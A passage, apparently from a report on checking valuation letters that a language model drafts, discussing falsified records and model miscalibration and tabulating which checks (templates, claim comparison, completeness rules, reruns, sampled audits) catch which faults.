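Someone can also write something untrue in a record. Brandes constructed a record that showed a disputed decision as unanimous, and it passed every automatic check. Only a comparison with a source that the decision-maker doesn't control can expose this. That source could be the building plans for a floor area, or the valuation software's log for a manual change.

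Finally, the record and the letter can both describe the model correctly while the value is wrong. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, nearly all of the remaining error came from the statistical model that supplied the estimates, and the language model repeated that error in fluent prose. None of the checks here can detect a badly calibrated valuation model. Suppose the home measures 104 square metres and the correction to 110 was a mistake. A letter that reports the correction passes every check, and is also the most likely to get the mistake fixed, because the owner can measure the home.

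The table assumes the office stores sale weights and reruns the model for every input that changed. "If drawn" means the official finds the fault only in sampled letters.

| Fault | Fixed text with slots | Claim comparison | Completeness rule | Rerun test | Sampled audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market named as the main cause | Prevented | Found | Missed | Found | If drawn |
| Sale without weight cited as a basis | Prevented only if the slot uses the weights | Found | Missed | Found | If drawn |
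| Corrected floor area left out | Prevented if the template covers corrections | Missed, unless the program adds up the amounts | Found | Found | If drawn |
| Contributions calculated with the wrong model version | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found if the effects differ | If drawn and rerun |
| Manual change missing from the record | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found, because the estimate differs from the imposed value | If drawn and rerun |
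| Wrong floor area in the record | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only if the official checks the home or its plans |
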